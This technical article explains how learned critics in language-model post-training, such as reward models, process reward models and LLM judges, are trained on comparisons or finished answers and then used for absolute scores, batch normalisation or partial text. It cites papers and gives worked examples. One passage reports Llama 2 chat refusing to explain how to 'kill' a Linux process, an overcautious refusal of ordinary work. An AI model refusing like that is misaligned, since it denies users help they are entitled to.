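# Mismatch between how learned critics are trained and how they are used in AI alignment

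## What learned critics are and the ways they are used

A learned critic is a machine-learning model trained to judge another model's output. Developers of AI assistants train critics because people cannot grade every answer that a language model produces in training. The critic learns from a limited number of human or AI judgements and then judges the remaining answers. Much of AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems do what people intend, therefore depends on whether the critic's scores remain accurate in the job it ends up doing.

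Critics are often used for a different job from the one they were trained to do. Suppose a company shows people pairs of finished answers, records which answer they prefer, and trains a critic to predict the choice. An engineer then uses the critic to steer a language model while it writes, so the critic must score unfinished text such as "The safest way to store the chemical is". It returns a score even though its training data contained no unfinished answers. Rashid, Wu and colleagues (2024) proved in *A Critical Look At Tokenwise Reward-Guided Text Generation* that a critic trained on finished answers can rank them perfectly and still give an unfinished answer any score.

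### From preferences to a critic

Learned critics are usually used in post-training, which turns a model that only continues text into one that answers questions. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) describes the classic pipeline, which OpenAI used for its InstructGPT model. Developers fine-tune the model on example answers, collect preferences between answers, train a critic on those preferences, and optimise the model against the critic. OpenAI used 33,000 prompts to train InstructGPT's critic and 31,000 to optimise the model against it. Labellers ranked four to nine answers per prompt, and a ranking of nine yields 36 pairs.

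The policy is the model that produces the answers. Given a prompt, it assigns a probability to each possible next token (a word or piece of a word) and generates an answer by sampling one token after another. The reference policy is the same model before optimisation against the critic.

The critic in this pipeline is a reward model, which maps a prompt and a response to a single score. Developers usually build it by adding a small output layer to a language model. This layer computes the score from the model's internal state at the last token of the response.

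To train it they use the Bradley-Terry loss. For a prompt x with a preferred response y₁ and a rejected response y₂, this is

loss = −log σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)).

The sigmoid σ turns a gap between scores into a predicted probability of preference, so a gap of 2 gives about 88%. The loss depends only on the gap, so adding a constant to the scores of all responses to one prompt, called a prompt offset, does not change the loss.

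### From a score to a better answer

Optimisation on the reward alone could carry the policy far from the fluent model it started as. Developers therefore maximise the expected reward minus β times the KL divergence, a measure of how far the policy has moved from the reference policy. For this objective the ideal policy has an exact form:

ideal policy(y | x) = reference policy(y | x) × exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x),

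where Z(x) makes the probabilities for each prompt sum to one. With β = 1, a response that scores one point above another gains on it by a factor of 2.7. With β = 0.1 the factor is about 22,000. In training, the same one-point gap meant only that people would prefer the first response about 73% of the time.

Nobody can compute that policy directly because Z(x) is a sum over every possible response, so algorithms approximate it by sampling. In Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), the policy generates a response, the reward model scores it at the end, and another learned model predicts at each token how much reward is still to come. The actual return minus this prediction is the token's advantage. The update raises the probability of tokens with a positive advantage and lowers the probability of those with a negative one. A token stops contributing to the update once its probability has moved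 a set fraction in the intended direction.

Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which the Chinese company DeepSeek introduced, does not use the second model. It samples a group of answers to one prompt, subtracts the group's mean reward from each answer's reward, and divides the result by the group's standard deviation. Every token in an answer gets the resulting value as its advantage. Rewards of 2, 1, 1 and 0 therefore lead to the same update as rewards of 0.02, 0.01, 0.01 and 0.

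Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) does not need a separate reward model. Solving the ideal-policy formula for the reward gives β log(policy probability / reference probability), plus a term that depends only on the prompt and cancels when two responses to the same prompt are compared. DPO puts the log-ratio term, called the implicit reward, into the Bradley-Terry loss and trains the policy directly on the preference pairs.

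A critic can also improve answers without changing the policy. In best-of-n sampling, the policy writes n responses to a prompt and the system returns the one the critic scores highest. Rejection sampling selects responses the same way, typically from 10 to 30 or more per prompt according to Lambert, and then fine-tunes the policy on the selected responses.

Reward-guided decoding applies the critic while the answer is still growing. At each step the reference policy proposes some likely next tokens, the critic scores the prefix (the text so far) extended by each, and the system chooses by the sum

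log reference probability of the token + r(extended prefix)/β.

According to *Towards Cost-Effective Reward Guided Text Generation* (2025), most methods for scoring prefixes start with a reward model for full answers and either apply it directly to prefixes, like the engineer in the opening example, or distil it into a separate model for prefixes. Deng and Raffel's *Reward-Augmented Decoding* (2023) scored prefixes with GPT-2, a small model, fine-tuned on labelled texts with a loss that covered every prefix.

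### Critics of other kinds

A process reward model (PRM) scores each step of a solution, such as a line of a mathematical argument. In the common version, annotators label every step as correct, neutral or incorrect, and the model learns to predict the label. Developers use PRMs to grade finished reasoning or to cut off weak branches during a search. Lambert points out that the labels reflect whether a step is sound and may not show whether the solution is on the right path, since a valid step may make no progress toward the answer.

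A value function estimates the final reward to expect if a given policy completes a prefix. PPO's critic is one example. Its training targets come from rollouts, completions sampled from the policy, so they shift as the policy changes. A prefix with an early mistake may have a low value under a weak policy but a high value under a strong one that usually corrects the mistake.

A value function can have the same architecture as an outcome reward model, a kind of verifier that also produces one number per token. Lambert therefore distinguishes the two by what they predict and where their targets come from. The outcome reward model learns from fixed labels, with every token of a solution labeled "right" or "wrong" according to whether the final answer is correct.

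A language-model judge is a general language model prompted, or further trained, to grade or compare responses. On the chat benchmark MT-Bench, for example, the judge receives a question and two answers, writes a short explanation, and then picks A, B or a tie. After such judges proved useful in evaluation, many developers used their verdicts as preference data for training. Safety filters, which chat applications run on prompts and responses to catch unsafe text, are also critics.

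The survey *Sailing by the Stars* (Wu, 2025) classifies critics by the form of the reward (a number, a written critique or an implicit signal), by whether they score responses singly or in pairs, and by whether they assess whole outputs or steps. It separately classifies when the reward is used, which can be in training, during generation, or afterwards when a system revises a draft. The two classifications are largely independent. Code written for one kind of critic will usually accept a number from another kind without raising an error.

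### What a small training error guarantees

Training makes a critic's average error small on the kind of input and the kind of question it was trained on. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback: A Statistical Perspective* (2026) formally states the limit on inputs. A reward model's good predictions on its training pairs do not guarantee good predictions on the optimised policy's pairs if those come from a different distribution.

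A critic with a low average error can still be unreliable for picking the best of many answers. A critic that scores 999 of every 1,000 answers exactly right and overrates the other by 10 points has an average error of only 0.01. But if we draw 1,000 answers at random and keep the one it scores highest, there is a 63% chance that the draw includes at least one overrated answer. If the accurate scores span only a few points, we will keep an overrated answer whenever the draw includes one.

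Even when the inputs stay the same, a critic can be unreliable if it is used to answer a different kind of question from the one it was trained on. A critic trained on comparisons may rank every pair of answers correctly but fail to show whether either is good enough to send to a user, because the comparisons did not define a threshold for good enough.

*Rufus-Air* (2026), an open post-training recipe, gives an ordinary example of the problem with inputs. It used an off-the-shelf reward model, Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B, to score the chosen and rejected responses in several preference datasets. The same reward model then supplied all the rewards for reinforcement learning, scoring answers the policy had just written. The reward model's average margin between chosen and rejected responses was widest on the dataset HelpSteer3. But during training it had trouble consistently scoring the policy's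 own answers to HelpSteer3's broader and more complex prompts, and the final model was trained on prompts from another dataset, HH-RLHF. This single observation cannot isolate a cause, but it fits the view that separating stored pairs and scoring fresh answers are different abilities.

### Objective mismatch

The idea has a history in model-based reinforcement learning, where a controller plans with a learned dynamics model, which predicts the next state of the environment from the current state and an action. Lambert, Amos and colleagues (2020), in *Objective Mismatch in Model-based Reinforcement Learning*, pointed out that engineers train the dynamics model for the likelihood of its one-step predictions but want a high reward from the controller. They compared likelihood and reward across 1,000 models for cartpole, the task of balancing a pole on a moving cart, and 2,400 models for a simulated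 running robot. Higher likelihood tended to go with higher reward on data from expert runs, but the trend disappeared on data that represented the full range of states.

They also sabotaged a cartpole model by changing only its last layer, about 1% of the parameters. They searched for weights that would lower the reward without lowering the likelihood. The reward fell from 176 to 98, and the likelihood rose slightly. The attack shows that two equally accurate models can differ greatly in usefulness, but it doesn't show how often ordinary training produces a bad one. The comparison across thousands of models is better evidence on that.

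Lambert and colleagues also tried a remedy, giving more weight in training to states near the best trajectory. It helped when data were scarce, but it requires knowing the best trajectory in advance. By 2023 there were enough other remedies that *A Unified View on Solving Objective Mismatch in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Wei, Lambert and colleagues, 2023) proposed a taxonomy of them.

In *The Alignment Ceiling*, Lambert and Calandra (2023) applied the idea to language models. They divided the process into reward model training, policy training, and evaluation, and argued that developers assume each pair is correlated without having shown it. They noted that reward models typically reach at most 60–75% agreement with held-out human preferences, yet developers commonly treat a rising reward as proof of a better policy. Unlike a cartpole task, language model training also has no true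 reward from the environment against which to check the learned one. DPO reduces the mismatch between the reward model and the policy by tying them together, but it doesn't change the choice of preference data or the evaluation.

*The Alignment Ceiling* is a position paper, and some of the symptoms it cites have other explanations. One is the refusal of Meta's Llama 2 chat model to explain how to "kill" a Linux process. Lambert himself later wrote in his textbook that it is inaccurate to blame such refusals on the training method, and pointed to the developers' data guidelines and to deployment settings such as the system prompt. The structural argument does not depend on this example, because the Bradley-Terry loss includes no term for the policy that will later be trained to raise the score, or for the evaluation that follows.

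"Objective mismatch" in this sense covers almost any problem that can arise in turning human preferences into a finished product. Four narrower questions help identify the problem with a particular critic.

1. What did training make the score mean? A Bradley-Terry score has meaning only relative to other responses to the same prompt, a PRM's score concerns the soundness of a step, and a value function's estimate belongs to one policy. Code that averages a score, compares it with a threshold or puts it in an exponent presupposes some meaning, perhaps a different one.

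2. Is the input complete? Half-sentences reach critics by accident as well as by design. Developers often cap the length of answers during reinforcement learning, and Lambert warns that answers cut off at the cap receive unpredictable scores from the reward model. His solution is to score only answers that reach their proper end and to give the rest a penalty.

3. Which policy produced it? Preference data often come from other models or from earlier versions of the policy. On-policy data, sampled from the policy currently in training or use, change with every update, so a critic that fitted the policy's outputs on the first day may not fit them a week later.

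4. How hard does the system select on the score? If a developer averages scores over many random answers, errors in both directions partly cancel. Picking the best of 1,000 answers, or running thousands of updates towards higher scores, favours exactly those answers that the critic overrates. Past some point the proxy reward (the critic's score) may go on rising while the gold reward (the trusted measure it stands in for) falls, which researchers call overoptimisation. A critic can therefore be good enough for a weekly quality report and still be a poor target for training.

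## Reward models trained on comparisons and used as absolute scores

A reward model trained with the Bradley-Terry loss learns only from pairs of answers to the same prompt. After training, it scores each answer individually, and engineers average those scores, compare them with thresholds and use them in reinforcement learning. Only some of these uses are safe, and one line of algebra helps a lot in identifying which.

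Let r be a trained reward model, and let r′ be a copy that adds a constant c(x) to the score of every answer to prompt x. For any training pair,

r′(x, y₁) − r′(x, y₂) = [r(x, y₁) + c(x)] − [r(x, y₂) + c(x)] = r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂).

The loss depends only on the difference between the scores of two answers to the same prompt, so adding a constant to every score for that prompt leaves the loss unchanged. Answers to one prompt may all score around 6 and answers to another around 1, and the reverse would fit the preference data equally well. In practice one network scores all prompts, so these offsets depend on its starting weights and how it generalises, and the loss does not correct them.

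### Which uses the offset affects

Suppose prompt A has two answers that score 6 and 5, and prompt B has two that score 1 and 0. The gap is 1 in each pair.

Best-of-n sampling returns the answer scored 6 for prompt A and the answer scored 1 for prompt B. It returns the same two answers if we subtract 5 from both of A's scores. Group-normalised advantages, as in GRPO, are also unaffected by such an offset, because subtracting each prompt's mean removes it.

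Suppose a reward model scores two answers to prompt A at 6 and 5 and two answers to prompt B at 1 and 0, and people prefer the higher-scored answer in each pair. If an engineer normalises over the whole batch, subtracting the batch mean of 3 gives +3, +2, −2 and −3 before division by the standard deviation. Training then reinforces both of A's answers, including the worse one, and discourages both of B's, including the better one. Subtracting each prompt's own mean gives +0.5 and −0.5 for each pair, so training reinforces only the better answer. With batch normalisation, the average difference between the prompts is five times the difference between a good and a bad answer, and it may come entirely from the per-prompt offset, which comparisons don't determine.

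A threshold fails in the same way. An engineer who fine-tunes only on answers scoring above 3 will keep both answers to A and neither answer to B. The claim that the policy "does better on A than on B" is equally unsupported.

If one reward model measures helpfulness and another harmlessness, the sum of their scores has the offset c₁(x) + c₂(x), which is again a constant for each prompt. The sum therefore has the problems above, but the offset doesn't affect the ranking within a prompt. Non-linear combinations are worse because the offsets can change that ranking. Suppose an engineer takes the lower of the two scores, and one answer has helpfulness 3 and harmlessness 1, while another has 1.5 and 2. The second answer wins by 1.5 to 1. If we add 2 to both harmlessness scores, which doesn't change the training loss, the first wins by 3 to 1.5. *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning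 Large Language Models* (Wang, Nagpal and colleagues, 2024) points out that any non-linear transformation of the score is sensitive to the offset.

### Why PPO can suffer although its ideal target does not

In the formula for the ideal KL-penalised policy, adding an offset c(x) to the reward multiplies exp(r/β) by exp(c(x)/β) for every answer to the prompt x. It also multiplies the normaliser Z(x) by the same factor, so the factors cancel and the offset does not change the policy that PPO approximates.

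The exact gradient has the same property. Wu, Zhu and colleagues (2023), in *Pairwise Proximal Policy Optimization*, start from the basic policy gradient for one prompt, subtract the average reward, and arrive at

gradient = Σ over all y₁, y₂ of (r(y₁) − r(y₂)) × π(y₂) × ∇π(y₁),

where π(y) is the policy's probability of answer y. Only differences between rewards remain. A constant added to all rewards drops out because the probabilities sum to one, so their gradients sum to zero.

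They nevertheless classify PPO as sensitive to the offset. The sum above runs over every possible answer, while a real training batch may contain only one answer to each prompt. PPO's value model, which predicts the reward still to come, also has to learn each prompt's offset. If the policy's answers to prompt A usually score 7 but the value model predicts only 2, an answer scoring 6 gets an advantage of +4, and the update makes this below-average answer more likely. Such errors cancel over enough samples, but they add noise in a small batch, and PPO's clipping and the common practice of normalising advantages over the batch make the cancellation inexact. The harm is therefore probably greatest early in training, before the value model has caught up, and in runs with few samples per prompt.

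### Scale and the "illusory advantage"

The Bradley-Terry loss does constrain the size of the gaps between scores. If people choose one answer over another 73% of the time, the loss is lowest at a gap of 1. A well-fitted gap therefore reflects how strongly people agree.

When a group contains two answers, group normalisation discards the size of the gap between their scores. Scores of 2.001 and 2.000 have a mean of 2.0005 and a standard deviation of 0.0005, so the advantages are +1 and −1. Scores of 6 and 5 also become +1 and −1. The reward model predicts a preference of only 50.02% in the first case, but the policy is trained on the same advantages as in the second.

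Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Pref-GRPO*, call this effect an illusory advantage and blame it for failures in training image generators. Their derivation treats the standard deviation of the group's scores as a constant and moves it outside the gradient, which shows that the size of the update is inversely proportional to it. GRPO therefore amplifies differences between scores more when the scores are closer together, and among nearly identical images those differences are often noise or a quirk of the reward model.

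In one experiment, researchers trained FLUX.1-dev, an open text-to-image model, on 5,000 prompts with eight images per prompt. When they used HPSv2, a model that scores one image at a time, the scores kept rising but the images became badly over-saturated from around step 160. With UnifiedReward, which also scores single images, the images drifted towards an unnaturally dark style. HPSv2 gave more tightly clustered scores and failed sooner. This is consistent with tight clustering contributing to the failure, but the two scorers also differ in other ways.

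Pref-GRPO addresses this by having a judge compare every pair of images in the group and using each image's win rate, the share of its comparisons that it wins, as its reward. On UniGenBench, the team's own benchmark of 600 prompts, the untrained model scored 61.30, training on UnifiedReward's scores raised that to 63.62, and Pref-GRPO reached 69.46. When the team kept UnifiedReward as the scorer but converted its scores into win rates, the model scored 64.32. Only 0.70 points of Pref-GRPO's 5.84-point gain over training on UnifiedReward's scores therefore came with the switch to win rates, and the rest came with a different judge that receives both images at once. The switch to win rates alone did visibly reduce the dark drift.

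Win rates may not work by removing the illusory advantage, because GRPO still divides them by their standard deviation. If eight images have eight different scores, their win rates are 0, 1/7, 2/7 and so on up to 1, however close the scores were, and the best image always gets an advantage of about 1.53. In a group of two, images scoring 2.001 and 2.000 get win rates of 1 and 0 and advantages of +1 and −1, just as they would with raw scores. Converting to win rates does remove the extra advantage for outliers, since an image far above the rest now earns no more than one that narrowly comes top. That may be why the drift slowed.

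*PEBS* (Raj, 2026) offers more direct evidence that magnitudes matter, arguing that DPO and PPO both use rewards as quantities, not ranks. The paper focuses on how raters differ in their use of a 0 to 100 scale. Some bunch their scores together, some spread them out, and some start from a higher baseline. For each rater, PEBS fits a line that converts the reward model's score to that rater's scale, then pulls the line towards the population average, more strongly for raters with few ratings.

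The per-rater adjustment is a line with a positive slope, so it cannot change the order of two answers, and accuracy at predicting which answer a rater preferred was 68.34% with and without it. The error in predicting the ratings themselves fell by 8.58% across 1,394 raters. Most of that reduction came from the baselines, since adjusting them alone gave 7.46% and adjusting the slopes alone gave 0.74%. Raj then ran PPO with a 7-billion-parameter policy. Training collapsed with the uncorrected reward once the KL divergence reached 1.0 but remained stable with the corrected reward, and a separate judge scored the results 2.16 points apart. If this is right, two reward signals with the same ranking accuracy produced very different policies. But Raj gives the experiment only one sentence in the main text, so the result should count as preliminary.

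### When a correct ranking is enough

Sun, Shen and Ton (2024), in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, argue that a reward model only needs to put responses in the right order, because its purpose is to identify the good response. Any increasing function of the true reward would therefore work. They call this property order consistency, and it leads them to replace the Bradley-Terry loss with an off-the-shelf binary classifier. They compared the approaches in more than 12,000 runs, covering six base models and two datasets, and found the classifiers an effective and more flexible alternative.

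The argument is correct for best-of-n, since the highest-scoring answer stays the highest under any increasing transformation of the scores. It also holds for rejection sampling that keeps the top few answers to each prompt, and for rewards based on win rates.

When a model is trained on the scores themselves, the gaps between scores matter as well as their order. If three answers score 0, 1 and 2, GRPO gives them advantages of −1.22, 0 and +1.22. If the scores are 0, 1 and 10, the order is the same but the advantages become −0.82, −0.59 and +1.41, so training now discourages the middle answer instead of treating it as neutral. The ideal KL-penalised policy changes even more. With β = 1, it multiplies the reference model's odds of giving the best answer rather than the middle one by 2.7 in the first case and by about 8,100 in the second.

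| Use of the score | Add a constant for each prompt | Double every score | Change scores but keep their order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-n | No effect | No effect | No effect |
| Group-normalised advantages | No effect | No effect | Changes updates in groups of three or more |
| Ideal KL-penalised policy | No effect | Same as halving β | Changes the policy |
| Batch-wide normalisation | Changes updates | No effect | Changes updates |
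| Fixed threshold | Changes what passes | Changes what passes | Changes what passes |
| Lower of two models' scores | Can change the winner | Can change the winner if only one model's scores double | Can change the winner |

The disagreement is largely about how the reward model will be used. Sun and colleagues describe the goal as picking out good responses at inference, and they are right for that use, while Raj is concerned with the gradient that a policy receives.

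Sun and colleagues also see no inherent advantage in comparing only answers to the same prompt, and argue that comparisons across prompts can be more effective. If an annotator compares an answer to prompt A with an answer to prompt B, the score difference contains c(A) − c(B), so the loss depends on the difference between the two prompts' offsets. Enough such comparisons would leave only a single constant shared by all prompts undetermined. The difficulty is what to ask the annotator, since "better" has a fairly clear meaning when comparing two explanations of photosynthesis but a much less clear one when comparing an explanation of photosynthesis with a limerick.

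### Removing the offset from the score

The oldest remedy is to centre the scores. Before training InstructGPT with reinforcement learning, OpenAI added a bias to the reward model so that human-written demonstrations scored zero on average. This takes almost no extra work, but the bias is the same for every prompt, so in the example above it would shift all four scores by the same amount and leave A's answers 5 points above B's.

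Some developers instead centre the scores during training, with a penalty that grows as the sum of the two scores in a pair moves away from zero. Raj trained the reward model behind PEBS with such a penalty. It would push scores of 6 and 5 towards 0.5 and −0.5, and scores of 1 and 0 towards the same values. This treats the average answer as equally good on every prompt, which is harmless when the policy only needs to learn which of its answers is better. But it makes the scores a poor basis for filtering data, because a prompt on which every answer is wrong will look the same as one on which every answer is right.

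A reference answer gives the score a more definite meaning. Wang, Nagpal and colleagues replace the raw reward with

u(x, y) = log σ(r(x, y) − r_ref(x)),

where r_ref(x) is the score of a reference answer to the same prompt. Both scores contain the offset, so it cancels. The expression inside the logarithm is the predicted probability that people would prefer the answer to the reference.

The transformation also changes how much the policy gains from further improvement. Suppose people would prefer one answer to the reference 99% of the time and another 99.9% of the time. With a KL weight of 1, optimisation multiplies the odds of the second answer over the first by 10 under the raw reward, but by only 1.01 under the transformed reward. Few people would notice the difference between these answers, and the reward model probably can't measure it. Well below the reference, the transformed reward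 is nearly linear in the raw reward, so the policy still gains a lot from improving bad answers.

The transformation also makes sums of rewards meaningful. If judgements of helpfulness and harmlessness are independent given the answer, the sum of the two transformed rewards is the log probability that the answer is good in both respects. An answer that beats the reference 90% of the time on each is then 1.8 times as likely to be good in both respects as one that beats it 99% of the time on one and 45% on the other. The sum of the raw rewards is the same for both answers.

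The main extra work is finding the reference. For harmlessness, the team used variations of "I can't answer that". For helpfulness, they sampled 64 answers to each prompt from the starting model and took the 85th percentile of their scores. They trained a small PaLM 2 model with PPO, using reward models of 220 million parameters. The transformed sum of rewards gave better answers than the raw sum at every level of KL divergence, and answers trained on the raw sum got worse once the policy had moved far from the starting model. The two evaluators were a prompted language model and a larger reward model trained on the same preference data, which might share some of the smaller reward models' errors.

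### Comparing answers during training

Another approach is to stop treating the score as absolute. In the algorithm of Wu and colleagues, which they call P3O, the policy writes two answers to each prompt, and the update depends on the difference between their rewards:

(r(y₁) − r(y₂)) × ∇ log(π(y₁)/π(y₂)) / 2,

with corrections for answers that an earlier version of the policy wrote. If the first answer scores higher, its probability rises relative to the second. The offset cancels in every pair, even when the batch is small, and P3O needs no value model. The team reports a better trade-off between reward and KL divergence than PPO or DPO, and better results with GPT-4 as the judge.

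P3O treats a whole answer as a single action. Xu, Zuo and colleagues (2025), in *A Unified Pairwise Framework for RLHF*, object that this wastes samples and makes it hard to work out which tokens deserve credit. Their method, developed at ByteDance, keeps PPO's token-level updates and changes the reward model. The model receives the policy's answer and a fixed anchor answer to the same prompt, and outputs the probability that the policy's answer is better. It compares them in both orders and averages the results, because language models often favour whichever answer comes first.

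The pairwise reward model was more accurate than a conventional one, at 69.5% against 65.8% on data like its training data and 74.4% against 70.9% on other prompts. The gains in the policy were smaller, with a 70-billion-parameter model's overall score on internal tests rising from 50.9 to 52.3. Results on public benchmarks were mixed. The score on GPQA, a set of hard science questions, rose from 52.1 to 55.1, while the score on LiveCodeBench, a programming test, fell from 47.4 to 45.9.

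The choice of anchor mattered about as much. Xu and colleagues sampled n answers from the starting model and used the one that a conventional reward model scored highest as the anchor. For a smaller policy, the overall score was 39.2 with a single random answer as the anchor, 41.7 with the best of 30, and 41.2 with the best of 50. They attribute the decline after 30 to errors in the reward model that picked the anchor. Even the worst of five answers made a better anchor than a random one, with a score of 40.1. They explain this by its more stable quality. A random answer may be excellent on one prompt and terrible on the next, so the same win probability means different things on different prompts. In effect, a random anchor reintroduces a kind of prompt offset. However, the differences between neighbouring settings are small, and the results have no error bars.

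An anchor keeps the number of comparisons manageable. Eight answers need eight comparisons with the anchor, or 16 model calls if each comparison runs in both orders, plus the one-time computation to produce the anchor. Comparing all n answers with each other takes n(n − 1)/2 comparisons, or 28 for eight answers and 120 for sixteen. In the *Pref-GRPO* experiments, switching from scoring answers individually to comparing all pairs raised the time for computing rewards from 3 to 7 seconds per step with groups of eight, and from 5 to 22 seconds with groups of sixteen. The computation grows much faster for a judge that writes out its reasoning before each verdict.

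### Judges that score one answer but learn from pairs

To reduce the number of model calls, *IRPM* (Song, Xie and colleagues, 2026) trains a language-model judge to read one answer, write a critique and give a score, so n answers need only n calls. Training such a judge would normally require people to grade individual answers, but IRPM uses preference pairs. For each pair, the judge writes four critiques of each answer, each with a score. A score for the preferred answer earns a reward of +1 if it exceeds the rejected answer's mean score by a set margin, and −1 otherwise. The rule is reversed for the rejected answer's scores. GRPO then uses these rewards to update the judge.

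With the same 21,000 preference pairs and the same 32-billion-parameter base model, a Bradley-Terry reward model averaged 71.6% on two benchmarks and a pairwise judge averaged 77.7%. IRPM, which judges one answer at a time, was almost as accurate as the pairwise judge, at 77.1%. To train a policy with eight answers per prompt, IRPM needed eight calls per prompt, while RRM, a pairwise judge that compares each answer with four others, needed 32. IRPM took 22 hours longer to train than RM-R1, another pairwise judge, but saved 61 hours in the policy's reinforcement learning. The Bradley-Terry model was the fastest of all.

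Jian, Ruan and colleagues (2025), in *PaTaRM*, use a similar scheme and add scoring criteria that the judge writes for each prompt. For comparison, they trained Bradley-Terry models on the same data. The Bradley-Terry models scored higher on RewardBench, 86.3 to 84.3 at 8 billion parameters. PaTaRM scored higher on RM-Bench, which tests whether style misleads a judge, 78.7 to 70.3. It also did better in 18 of 20 comparisons in which each model picked the best of eight answers. Best-of-n ignores the offset, so that advantage must come from better judgement within each prompt. The better judgement might well come from reasoning about explicit criteria before scoring, rather than from anything that makes scores comparable across prompts.

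The two teams disagree about how to reward the judge. Song and colleagues tried a reward that grew smoothly with the gap between preferred and rejected scores, and training collapsed. The judge kept widening gaps that already had the right sign, and they suspect that GRPO's normalisation made this worse. Jian and colleagues found that their 8-billion-parameter judge collapsed with a constant reward for any gap in the right direction, but stayed stable with a slightly larger reward for gaps above 2. Yet the constant reward is very similar to the rule that worked best for Song's team. Both teams built their 8-billion-parameter judges on Qwen3-8B, but their data and preliminary training differed, and neither team established which difference was responsible.

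Both methods also leave the original gap. Their rewards depend only on how scores for the preferred answer compare with scores for the rejected answer to the same prompt, so adding a constant to all of a prompt's scores would not change the rewards, just as it would not change the Bradley-Terry loss. If a score of 7 has any meaning across prompts, it presumably comes from what the language model already knew about rating scales. Wang, Nagpal and colleagues note that the ambiguity disappears if individual answers in the training data are labeled good or bad, because an ordinary classification loss then makes the score an estimate of the log-odds that an answer is good. Those labels are expensive, but a developer who wants to discard every answer below a certain quality will need at least some of them.

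## Reward models trained on finished answers and used on unfinished text

Comparisons between finished answers determine a reward model's scores for finished answers, up to one constant per prompt, but don't constrain its scores for unfinished ones. Engineers score unfinished answers anyway because this lets them steer a language model while it writes, without retraining it.

### Guiding every token with a full-answer score

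*ARGS* (Khanov, Burapacheep and Li, 2024) proposed a simple form of reward-guided decoding, in which a reward model trained on full answers scores prefixes directly. For each of the k most likely next tokens (10 in the main experiments), ARGS adds the token's log-probability to w times the reward model's score for the prefix with that token appended. The greedy version then chooses the token with the highest sum.

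The weight w corresponds to 1/β. Suppose the text so far is "The safest way to store the chemical is", and the language model gives "in" a probability of 0.6 and "away" a probability of 0.2. If the reward model gives the text a score of 1 when extended with "in" and 2 when extended with "away", then with w = 1.5 the sums are 0.99 and 1.39, and ARGS selects "away".

Khanov and colleagues tested this on HH-RLHF, a dataset of human preferences about helpful and harmless answers. Their reward model matched 74.58% of held-out preferences between finished answers. Guidance raised the average reward of finished answers by 19.56% over greedy decoding, and GPT-4 rated the guided answer better or equal in 64.33% of comparisons.

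As Khanov and colleagues increased the weight w, however, the average reward peaked and then fell. The same reward model guided the text and scored the finished answers, so a difference between two reward models cannot explain the fall. Past the peak, giving more weight to the model's scores for prefixes led to finished answers that it scored lower. The researchers suspect that a large weight favours short-term reward at the expense of coherence.

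### What the training loss leaves open

Rashid and colleagues proved that training with the Bradley-Terry loss leaves prefix scores arbitrary, because the loss includes only the scores of finished answers. They give the example of a reward model that scores every prefix 0 and every finished answer correctly. With this model, ARGS adds 0 to every candidate's score until the final token, so the language model writes what it would have written without guidance up to that point.

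Unlike a prompt offset, arbitrary prefix scores do not cancel, because each candidate that ARGS compares at a step can have a different one.

A real reward model uses the same weights for prefixes and finished answers, so its prefix scores will not be random. The theorem shows only that the loss does nothing to make them right. Finding out how good they are requires experiments and a definition of the right score for a prefix.

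### The ideal score for a prefix

The ideal KL-penalised policy gives each finished answer its reference probability times exp(r/β), divided by Z. To find how likely this policy is to begin with a given prefix, we add up the probabilities of all the answers that begin that way:

ideal(prefix) = reference(prefix) × E[exp(r/β) | prefix] / Z,

where E is the average over completions sampled from the reference policy. Dividing the value for the prefix plus one token by the value for the prefix alone gives the ideal probability of that token:

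ideal(token | prefix) ∝ reference(token | prefix) × E[exp(r/β) | prefix + token].

This is the rule for reward-guided decoding, provided that the score of a prefix is

V(prefix) = β log E[exp(r/β) | prefix].

For a finished answer there is nothing left to average over, and V equals the ordinary reward.

*Towards Cost-Effective Reward Guided Text Generation* gives an example for comparing this score with other possible scores. In the example, the reference policy always completes prefix A into an answer with reward 4. It completes prefix B into an answer with reward 6 half the time and one with reward −6 the other half.

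| Score | Prefix A | Prefix B |
|---|---|---|
| Expected reward | 4 | 0 |
| Ideal score, β = 10 | 4 | 1.70 |
| Ideal score, β = 1 | 4 | 5.31 |
| Reward of the best completion | 4 | 6 |

The expected reward of B is low because it is calculated as if the reference policy will write the rest unguided. But guidance continues after this token, and with β = 1 it will almost always avoid the bad ending. The ideal score is then 6 minus a penalty of 0.69 for steering away from half of the reference policy's completions. A larger β penalises this steering more heavily and moves the ideal score towards the expected reward, while a smaller β moves it towards the reward of the best completion. The preference between A and B flips at a β of about 3.

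A person's opinion of the fragment is also different from its ideal score. "Mixing bleach with ammonia is" may look alarming on its own, but its ideal score is high if the policy nearly always continues it with a warning.

Nobody can calculate V exactly for a real language model, because the number of possible completions grows exponentially with their length. Estimating V from a few sampled completions works poorly when β is small. If one completion in 100 gets a reward of 10 and the rest get 0, V is about 5.4 at β = 1, but ten samples will miss the good completion 90% of the time and give an estimate of 0. Sampling is also slow. Xu, Sehwag and colleagues (2024), in *GenARM*, timed Transfer-Q, which extends each of ten candidate tokens by 20 more tokens before scoring it. Transfer-Q took 131 seconds to write 128 tokens, while ARGS took 8 seconds.

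### How existing reward models score fragments

In *From Outcomes to Processes*, Xie, Xu and colleagues (2025) cut both answers in each HH-RLHF pair to the same length and scored them with reward models. The models gave the beginning of the preferred answer the higher score in only 57% of pairs at 5 tokens and 60% at 50 tokens, where guessing would give about 50%.

Xie and colleagues treat 100% as the ideal, but no scorer could get near that from the first five tokens, which reveal little about which answer will turn out better. Even the reward models they trained on prefixes reached only a little above 55% at 5 tokens and about 65% at 50. At 50 tokens, this training raised the figure by about 5 points, from about 60%, and much of the remaining gap may be impossible to close.

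They define score consistency to mean that if one answer scores at least as high as another, each of its prefixes must score at least as high as the other's prefix of the same length. They prove that a reward model with this property leads a greedy search to the answer it scores highest. The property is very demanding, though. Suppose the best and worst answers to a prompt both begin with "The", and a middling one begins with "A". The best answer requires "The" to score at least as high as "A", and the worst requires it to score no higher, so the two tie and the search has no basis for choosing between them.

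They also had GPT-4 and DeepSeek-V3 stand in for human readers and judge the fragments on their own. Reward models agreed with these judgements in more than 65% of pairs at every length. But the fragment judged better was the beginning of the better finished answer in fewer than 45% of pairs at 5 tokens and fewer than 65% at 50. It seems that a full-answer reward model scores a fragment roughly as a reader would, as a piece of text in its own right, and that this score only weakly predicts the quality of the finished answer.

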